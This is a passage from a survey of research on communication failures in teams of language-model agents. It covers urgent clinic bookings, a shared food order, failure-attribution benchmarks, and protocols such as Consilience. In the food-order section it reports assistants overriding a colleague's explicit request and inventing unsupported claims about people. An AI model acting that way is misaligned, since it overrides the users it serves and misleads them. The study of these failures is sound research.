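| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% / 90% | 45% / 70% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83% / 92% | 68% / 76% |

Scattering the facts hurt most of the teams badly, but it made almost no difference to Opus 5's teams. They missed the deadline for 996 of 4,180 urgent patients when the facts came in one call, and for 1,034 of 4,180 when the facts were scattered. Lack of information therefore can't explain most of their failures.

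Paliskara and colleagues also checked which agents had which facts. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 missed, some agent had every fact about the patient's urgency by the end. In 57%, the agent handling the patient already had them all when it last acted. Those cases look like that agent's own error, since the clinic's procedure told agents to move routine appointments for more urgent patients. In another 23%, one agent had all the facts, but it was the wrong agent or it got them too late. In the remaining 20%, no agent ever had all the facts. Opus 5's agents usually booked the patients they missed for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative such as a waiting list, and some agent had all the facts in only 47% of the scattered cases they missed.

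Teams that couldn't send messages did at least as well as teams that could for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, whose silent agents often stopped responding altogether. For Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81% of cases and communicating teams in 69.5%. Agents in silent teams could still share information, because every agent could read and write notes on the patients' charts. Whoever opens a chart next can see the note, so its writer doesn't have to know which agent needs it, as the sender of a message does. Messages may also have distracted agents from booking, though the experiment doesn't test this.

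Better instructions raised the agents' success rates above those of the coordinators. The most successful set told agents not to end an urgent call without a same-day booking, to act on what they heard about other patients, and to book before doing anything else. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for their coordinators. The coordinators did not get these instructions and might have improved too, but the results suggest that much of the clinic's problem lay in how individual agents handled a call.

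### A dinner order sent too soon

In the last environment, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people, one of whom has a particular request. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a limit of $92. Darius has coeliac disease. According to a note to his assistant, two side dishes are enough for him, and the team should not spend the budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him. The other three can then have proper main courses, for a total of $91.90. If somebody's assistant decides that Darius needs a main course too, another person has to settle for less.

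With Opus 5, the coordinator honoured the request in 88% of episodes and communicating teams did so in 44%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely honoured it. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, depending on the model, the assistant who placed the order had been sent the request. But assistants saw incoming messages only at the start of their next turn, so a busy assistant could place the order before seeing the request. The request had reached the assistant's context before the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it arrived before the order, and 19% to 36% of the time when it didn't.

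An unread message is a failure between agents, but many of the agents in this environment also misbehaved individually. In 65% to 77% of episodes, at least one assistant made a change that went against the request, such as removing something the person had asked for. Assistants also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5's episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5's. Another model judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not establish that either behaviour caused the teams' poor results. But an agent that invents facts is not behaving correctly, so these teams' failures are weaker evidence about communication than the missed messages alone would be.

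Written house rules helped, but did not stop the interference. The rules for food orders told assistants to leave other people's items alone unless the owner's assistant had agreed. With these rules, teams honoured the request in 58% of episodes with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5. In more than 90% of the cases where an assistant overrode the request by changing another person's items, it still did so before that person's assistant had sent it any message.

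Paliskara and colleagues also reran failed episodes. With no changes, 45.5% of Opus 5's and 30% of Sonnet 5's succeeded the second time, so a fix has to beat those rates to show that it helped. Letting only a designated lead place the order made no difference, presumably because the lead could still order before reading its messages. Blocking the order until the assistant had read its messages raised the success rates to 73% for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5.

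## Were the members really correct, and how can one tell?

A sceptic can argue that in most of these cases, some member did not behave correctly. If the group already had what it needed to succeed, some message or series of messages would have prevented the failure, and at least one member could have sent that message but didn't. An agent that doesn't share a useful fact, or never asks what the others know, has not behaved correctly. On this view, every group failure is some member's failure, and the members of a failed group can all count as "correct" only if the standard for members is too low.

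This objection doesn't apply to the two generals, because no further message would help them. It is more likely to apply to teams of language models, because their members can usually write anything to anyone.

One reply is that an agent has a duty to ask only if it has reason to suspect that something is missing. If every agent had to question every other before acting, a team of 100 would send 9,900 questions, most of them pointless. Whether an agent had such a reason depends on the case. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent systems run by a single organisation gives an invented example in which the agents seem to have been at fault. A forecasting agent at a retailer predicts that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300% and tells two other agents. One orders enough stock to meet the demand, while the other raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the stock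 arrives. Both agents could have known that prices affect sales, so each had good reason to check what the other was doing.

Another of their examples is harder to judge. During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable". The first agent means that the substation is no longer about to fail, although it can't yet carry a full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents that they can use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the two meanings, not to an error. Neither agent noticed that any information was missing, because the word had an obvious meaning for each. The sceptic can still point out that the second agent promised residents more than the first agent had told it.

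The fault may also lie in a rule that no member chose. A monitor that can only compare its load with 10 cannot ask a question, however useful the answer would be. The sceptic can fairly blame the monitors' designer, who could have compared the reporting rule with the alarm rule. But this gives up the original claim that the members were at fault, because the designer is not a member of the group, and replacing the members with more careful ones would not have corrected the rules. There may not even be a single designer to blame, if two people each wrote a rule that made sense by itself.

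### Replacing one member at a time

Asking whether a better member would have prevented the failure is more useful than asking who deserves blame. One can test this by replacing one member at a time with an ideal one and checking whether the group then succeeds. The ideal member is honest and has the same private information and channels as the member it replaces, but it makes the best possible use of them and may depart from the rule that member followed.

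Suppose all three monitors have loads of 9, and the designer replaces any one of them with an ideal monitor, which reports its load even when the rule doesn't require it. The central program would compute a total of 9, but it sounds the alarm only when the total is more than 25. Two ideal monitors would bring the total only to 18. An ideal central program that can only listen wouldn't help either, because to catch this overload it would have to sound the alarm every time all the monitors were silent. But if the designer changes the common rule so that every monitor always reports, the total is 27 and the alarm sounds. The failure is therefore in the rule, not in any one member.

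This result depends on what the ideal member is allowed to do. A central program that could query the monitors would request all three loads, and replacing that one member would be enough. But if the original program had no way to query them, adding that ability would change the protocol as well as the member.

Language-model agents can usually ask questions, so replacing a single member may help them more than it helps the monitors. There is a hint of this in one HiddenBench experiment, where adding a single contrarian helped GPT-4.1's groups about as much as telling every agent to share everything. But a contrarian is not an ideal member, and adding one badly hurt Gemini's groups.

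The test also gives no single answer when several replacements would each work. In the power cut, the grid agent could have prevented the second blackout by adding "but it can't take a full load yet", and the announcement writer could have prevented it by asking whether residents could use power normally. The test can't show which of them should have acted differently.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for investigating accidents among robots and software agents, use a graded measure of responsibility instead of naming one culprit:

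ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|).

Here X is a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the harm, and W is a set of other events that have to stay as they were for this to work. In the power cut, changing either agent's action is enough, so X has one member, W is empty, and each agent gets the full score of 1. The scores are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. For the monitors, all three silences would have to change, so each monitor would get 1/3.

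Audita would not assign those thirds, because it counts an omission only if a duty required the missing action, and the monitors had no duty to report a load of 9. Du and Chen also prove that their method never finds a rule-following agent culpable, since culpability requires a breach of duty as well as a causal contribution. This protects an innocent agent from others that try to frame it. But a badly written rule can then cause an accident for which the audit finds nobody culpable, unless the rule's writers had a recorded duty to check it.

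Anyone who runs the replacement test on language models also has to allow for luck. Nearly half of the group bookings that Opus 5's teams got wrong succeeded when rerun with no changes, so a single success after replacing a member shows very little. One has to run both the original team and the changed team many times and compare their success rates.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Safety engineers have long had a similar argument about who is to blame for what Leveson calls system accidents, in which every component meets its specification. Such accidents can also happen in an organisation where everyone does their job. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that doing those jobs reliably is not enough to ensure safety, because the jobs often serve other goals, such as meeting a launch date.

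The probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how such an interaction can happen. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the software could shut down the engines. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, tests showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, with the lander still on its parachute. The software accepted a signal as a landing if it lasted for two readings in a row. It began using the sensor data 40 metres above the ground and would then have shut down the engines at once, so the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

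The sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, and engineers knew about the false signal. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software was supposed to ignore such signals, but the written requirement did not describe them, so the software's designers did not properly account for them. The replacement test again gives two answers, since either a sensor without the false signal or software that discarded early signals would have saved the lander.

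The case involved ordinary human mistakes, so it is not a pure example of correct parts failing together. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that tests had missed the problem because the sensors were wired incorrectly, and that nobody repeated the tests with the right wiring. The cause is also only the most probable one. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory's review board, covers several possibilities, and no flight data confirm any of them.

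Whether designers are to blame for such accidents depends partly on whether they could have prevented them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and quickly affect one another. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because a designer does not have to foresee every accident to make a system safer. Ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact. If they are right, a designer can be at fault for leaving agents tightly dependent on one another, even if nobody could have predicted the resulting misunderstanding.

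Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that the best explanations of accidents go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. Engineers who blamed the lander's software would correct it, but asking why the requirement left out a known signal and why nobody repeated the tests could also help them with the next spacecraft.

### What the failure categories imply

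In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures by type instead of looking for the agent at fault. They developed their taxonomy, MAST, by closely reading 150 records of teams at work. They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification.

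Human annotators classified the failures consistently, with an agreement score (κ) of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they only had to agree on what kind of failure had occurred, which is easier than agreeing on who should have prevented it.

MAST's category names can mislead readers about fault. It lists disobeying the task specification under system design, although an agent that disobeys clear instructions has not behaved correctly by even the simplest standard. It lists failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input under inter-agent misalignment, although a sceptic would call both a member's error. A large share of failures under system design would therefore not prove that the members behaved correctly.

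The categories are more useful for deciding where to add checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to three places: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. Citing work on system safety, it concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

MAST may also miss some of the failures that matter most when agents have private information. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that its records come from teams with a shared coordinator and workspace. They treat the "silent lead", an agent that contacts none of its peers, as a more acute form of a failure MAST lists, failing to ask for clarification. But they find no MAST equivalent for a team that never discovers that a member has an ability the team needs.

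### Which agent, and at which step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, apply something like the replacement test to single actions. They call an error decisive if replacing that action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

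Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Language models found the task much harder:

| | Best automated method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 53.5% | about 21% |
| Decisive step | 14.2% | about 12% |

These results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Even with that model, the methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together than for analyzing any single one. In the one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

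Their definition makes it easier to find a single culprit than the replacement test does, because it assumes that all the agents act correctly after the corrected step. Suppose the three monitors took turns, and we count each silence as a mistake. Correcting the first monitor's silence would also correct the other two and the alarm would sound, so the first monitor would be responsible only because it went first.

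Researchers have since handled shared responsibility in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still looks for one agent and one step. *DCFA* (2026) allows for errors that jointly cause a failure. If no single correction is enough, it chooses the one that would reduce the failure most, but for the monitors, three corrections would tie. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets its judge name several agents and tells it to leave out those that only followed a faulty agent's instructions.

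*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations. Three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 records, without being told what the right strategy was. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some of these disagreements were about how the team of agents should have approached the task. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will consider it an error to start with code, while an expert who accepts that approach will not.

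Some experts may have been wrong and others may have marked minor slips, so their disagreement alone doesn't prove that several explanations are valid. The power cut is better evidence, because either of two changes would clearly have prevented the failure. But the disagreement does mean that a benchmark with one correct answer per failure will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

Therefore, In and colleagues asked language models for several explanations and scored how well the models' ranking of steps matched the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on a hand-built system and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that models are better at this task than Who&When suggested. But part of the difference comes from the scoring, because their method gives credit for a partly correct ranking and Who&When requires the exact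 step.

### The message that nobody sent

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to identify the cause. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise in a complete record, or no decisive step may exist because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third, where only the agents as a group can be held responsible. Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which people will answer for the system, such as its owner or whoever approved it, so that accountability does not depend on finding a culprit.

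A missing message is hard to detect even when the record is complete. An investigator can notice that the word "stable" in the log of the power cut is ambiguous, but would have no word to question if the grid agent had sent nothing. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that a communication error can be imperceptible because an agent never contacted another that it should have. Such an error can't be marked in Who&When either, because exactly one agent acts at each step and a silence is not a step, so an annotator can only mark something that an agent did instead.

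Experimenters can search a transcript for the facts they handed out, but in a working system nobody has a list of facts to search for. Ten agents that can all message one another directly could send 90 messages in each round, and most of the unsent ones would have been useless. To recognise the unsent message that mattered, an investigator has to know what the silent agent knew and what another agent needed at that moment.

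Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest having a language model read each agent's reasoning from around the time of the failure, or asking an agent to explain what it knows about the task. The reasoning may show that an agent considered sending a fact and decided against it, although written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does. If the agent never saw that the fact mattered, its reasoning may not mention it. Asking the agent could still bring the fact out, if its context has survived and the investigator thinks to ask the right agent.

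## Do stronger models or better rules of exchange repair the failure?

When a team fails, its designer can use a more capable model or keep the model and change the protocol. Researchers disagree about which matters more.

The argument for better models is that a capable agent can suspect that others hold different facts, ask for them, and notice when two reports conflict, all without a protocol that makes it do so. Anthropic's hidden-profile tests fit this view, since Mythos 5 did far better than the other models under the same rules. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with different information defuse a bomb, also fits it. With two of the models, most communication failures arose because the team never settled on a shared code. Stronger teams more often completed the exchange and went wrong later, and 60% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's losses were reasoning errors.

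The case for better rules is that models often have abilities they don't use without prompting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models have much of the social knowledge they need, but that roles and fixed stages have to activate it. In *Sanzaru*, a team of three agents solved 41% of the bombs, while a single agent solved 90% of the same ones. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave one Claude Opus 4.8 agent two specifications for the same program. The agent succeeded on 86% of tasks when the specifications complemented each other and 62% when they conflicted. The study attributes single agents' failures to lack of ability, and teams' failures mainly to coordination problems.

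Changing the rules doesn't always work either. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues found that simple changes to prompts or protocols did not fix the failures in their taxonomy. Some failures clearly come only from the exchange, and others only from an agent's ability. Cleverer generals still could not attack safely, and an agent that adds wrongly needs better arithmetic under any protocol.

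### Separating the two repairs

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Zhengye Han built artificial tasks that each contain one kind of failure, then changed either the model or the rules. Han uses "institutions" to mean rules about who sees what, which reports count, and how the group stores and presents them.

In one task, a group must pick the right answer from twelve options, A to L. The workers hold sixteen cards, each with a clue such as "the answer is neither K nor E", and no worker has enough clues to find the answer alone. One rule of exchange requires each worker to copy its cards into a standard form. Software checks the copies against the cards, and a final agent receives one table of all the valid clues. A team using the small model Llama 3.1 8B with this rule beat a team using Llama 3.3 70B without it by 58 points, though both teams made five model calls.

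The rule worked only when it brought enough clues together:

| Workers × cards each | Deciding clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 3 × 4 | 76% | 96% |
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 100% |

This result is unsurprising, because a better model can't deduce an answer from clues it never receives. The software that checks the copies has access to every card, so a designer who has that software could give the cards directly to the final agent. The experiment identifies the cause of the failure well but offers little practical repair.

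Han also tested groups that receive bad reports. In one task, several reports repeat the same misleading clue, and voting or debating only reinforces it. Checking the reports against the original records put the 8B team 68 points ahead of the 70B team. The check has to cover what a report says. When one report in a fixed discussion misstated a clue but was correctly formatted, checking it against the record gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking only its format.

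To check that a gain came from a rule's information rather than its extra steps, Han ran versions that kept the steps but made the information useless, such as credentials that no longer showed who was an expert. Some rules did poorly on this test. For example, a shared record of the latest observations helped three models only 15 to 30 points more than a broken version did, and only one of these differences was clearly above zero.

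Stronger models made some rules unnecessary. In three tasks (tracking updates, finding the relevant expert and handling unreliable reporters), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from a working rule than from a broken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro could partly do without the rules, and DeepSeek V3.2 still needed them. The card task was not among the three. Each model had only ten paired trials per task and could see the raw information. A strong model can therefore replace a rule that organises facts it already has. The results give little evidence about rules that deliver facts the model lacks, because it would have to ask for those facts and the tasks did not let it.

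### Deciding whether to keep talking

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, designed a protocol that decides after every message what the group should do next. The early-warning system for debates only predicted trouble, whereas this one intervenes. Each round has five steps:

1. Every agent states how likely it thinks each answer is. Software averages these opinions and scores the discussion for uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length and premature consensus.
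2. A controller proposes a move: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, seek a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. Some controllers can also call a vote.
3. Software tries every available move in a separate copy of the discussion. If the proposed move scores almost as well as the best one, it stands. Otherwise, the best one replaces it.
4. For a challenge or clarification, the agent whose opinion differs most from the average speaks. For the other two moves, the agent that has spoken least does.
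5. The message joins the discussion, and the cycle repeats until a vote, a stopping rule or the round limit ends it.

The protocol keeps a group talking by penalizing premature consensus. The penalty applies when the average belief in one answer exceeds 0.70, the last message brought little new evidence (a score below 0.30), and the discussion is still in its early rounds (before round five if there are three possible answers). If the average belief is 0.8 and the evidence score is 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. The simplest controller, a set of fixed rules, then tends to order a challenge. It allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, when belief in one answer is strong, disagreement is low, and no penalty applies.

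"Almost as well" means that a move's regret is no higher than a set threshold. Regret is how much worse the discussion scores after that move than after the best available one. Babu and colleagues set the threshold for each round by running the controller on calibration tasks and recording its regret. With 19 regrets recorded for a round and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th smallest. The regret of a new proposal at that round then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, provided that the new discussion and the calibration discussions come from the same process, with the same model, prompts and rules.

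This guarantee covers one round at a time, not a whole discussion, and replacing moves in early rounds can make later rounds unlike the calibration data. The guarantee holds even for a bad controller, because its large regrets raise the threshold. Most importantly, a low regret doesn't mean that the answer is correct, because the score rewards confidence and agreement whether or not the group is right. Babu and colleagues state this limit.

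The gains on HiddenBench were nevertheless large. Averaged over 12 models, groups that took turns in a fixed order were right about 26% of the time, compared with 83% for groups under the fixed-rules controller.

| Model | Fixed turns | Consilience, fixed rules | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 29% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 93% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 100% | 95% |

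The controlled groups often beat agents that had every fact from the start. They can do so because the fully informed agents answered without discussion, while the protocol makes its agents say how each fact supports or eliminates an answer. The protocol also uses far more computation. A group of four that tries four moves must generate at least four messages and sixteen updated opinions to add one message to the discussion.

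Calibration added little accuracy. The same controller averaged 83.0% on those models with step 3's acceptance test and 82.4% without it. Removing the move that brings in quiet agents lowered accuracy most, and removing the search for new facts also lowered it substantially. This fits the diagnosis that the agents don't share the facts that decide the answer, as does the success of the much simpler exchange-then-decide protocol. The results partly support both positions, since new rules nearly tripled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's advantage over the smallest model, from 25 points to 71.

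### Is a team worth having?

In a hidden profile, the facts are already divided among the agents, but often a designer could avoid communication failures by giving the whole task to one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using up to nine models on six benchmarks. In independent teams, agents work apart and software joins their outputs. In decentralised teams, agents debate one another. In centralised teams, one agent directs the rest and checks their work, and hybrid teams add some direct contact between workers.

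Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. Error amplification has two definitions. The task-level definition is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. The transcript-level definition is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Overhead | Error amplification, transcript | Error amplification, tasks |
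|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. Kim and colleagues give a somewhat higher range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already fail more than half the time.

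Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63%, compared with 35% for single agents, because separate agents could study news, regulatory filings and operations at the same time. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, scoring between 17% and 35% compared with 57%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

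Kim and colleagues matched the budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent taking 7.2 turns could therefore spend about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team taking 44.3 turns could spend only about 110. But the match may have been loose, because they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams, a gap that equal token use and nearly equal success rates could not produce.

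Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts only 37% of the variation in success among configurations held out from the fit. A version that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicts 36%, so the coordination measures add almost nothing. One reason is that Kim and colleagues used a single value of each measure for each team structure on all six benchmarks. The measures can therefore distinguish between team structures, but not show how well a particular team communicated. The statistical model is better at ranking structures, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

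The best-known result is a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent is right about 45% of the time. If it holds, stronger models will make many teams unnecessary, but that doesn't mean the remaining teams will communicate better. The evidence for the threshold is weaker when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service, where one agent spoke to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent in those.

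The designers caused part of that loss through a communication failure. The agent that gave the orders had never seen the list of database tools, and 13% of its orders named a tool that didn't exist. The database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the first agent the tools in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but they did not rerun the main experiment.

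*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent in one framework, BenchAgent, using the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. On 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, the single agent scored 76.7%. One team design, EvoAgent, scored 79.7%, and the other five scored between 67.9% and 74.9%. About 65 of EvoAgent's 101 extra correct answers over the single agent came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and EvoAgent did worse than the single agent on mathematics.

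Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each run of an agent but not a team's total tokens, so the conditions were not fully equal. ChatEval, a debating team, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower, while two of the weaker teams used only about a third as many. Every agent could also see the question, so the study tests whether extra agents help with a task that one agent can attempt, not how to repair a group whose facts are divided among its members.

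### What central control costs

When agents share files, the usual repair is to let one party assign the work. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this using teams of up to five agents and programming projects of twenty parts each. The experimenters assigned the parts in one condition and let the agents discuss and choose their own in the other.

The structure of the work limits what any assignment can achieve. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* agents can be at most

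1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast as one. For five agents, this is about 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times when 20% is. Teams with assigned parts were typically 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while teams that organised themselves were slower than one agent, at 0.88 times. The self-organising agents overwrote one another's files, started parts before the code they depended on existed, and spent whole rounds talking without finishing anything. They had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the others.

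Assigned teams had a different weakness, because no other agent could take over a slow agent's work. The slowest agent typically finished a round 2.6 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organising teams, and the delay was longer when later parts depended on earlier ones. The experiment also favoured central control, because the experimenters knew in advance how the parts fitted together. A language model coordinating the team would have to work that out and could get it wrong, as the agent that ordered non-existent tools did.

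### When one repair undoes another

Each repair addresses a particular failure, and many have a side effect that matters for a different one:

| Failure | Repair | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave deciding facts unsaid | Ask quiet agents for new facts | False private facts spread too |
| False reports persuade the group | Check reports against their source | The group ignores true facts that it can't check |
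| A majority sways a correct agent | Vote before discussing | Private facts stay private |
| Agents overwrite one another's work | Assign the work centrally | The group depends on one plan and on its slowest member |
| An agent acts before reading its messages | Block the action until it has read them | Urgent actions take longer |
| An agent combines facts wrongly | Use a stronger model | Copies may still share the same mistakes |

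The conflict over discussion is the hardest to avoid. Suppose five agents each hold one clue, and one agent has misread its clue. If each clue points to the answer by itself, the agents can vote without talking, and the mistake affects one vote in five, whereas discussion might spread it. But if the answer follows only from all five clues together, the agents can't work it out without exchanging their clues, including the misread one.

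Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the team's final answer on 371 questions in one ChatEval run on school maths. The team changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong ones, although every agent had the whole question. On a second benchmark used by Babu and colleagues, about group travel, discussion raised accuracy from 25% to 50%, so the agents did need to talk. But accuracy was 67% with a language-model controller that could call a vote and 62% with one that couldn't. Babu and colleagues suggest that further talk can reinforce a wrong answer once the useful evidence has come out.

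Limiting who talks to whom can also make a group more reliable but slower to reach a conclusion. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2022) found this in some simulations of scientists who learn from one another's experiments. Zollman (2025), reviewing later work on such networks, finds that whether more connections are good or bad depends on the learning problem and the community.

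*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that teams of language models resist the spread of errors better when they have few connections, but make better use of a helpful insight when they have many. Two methods that learn which connections to remove balanced these effects no better than random networks with a moderate number of connections.
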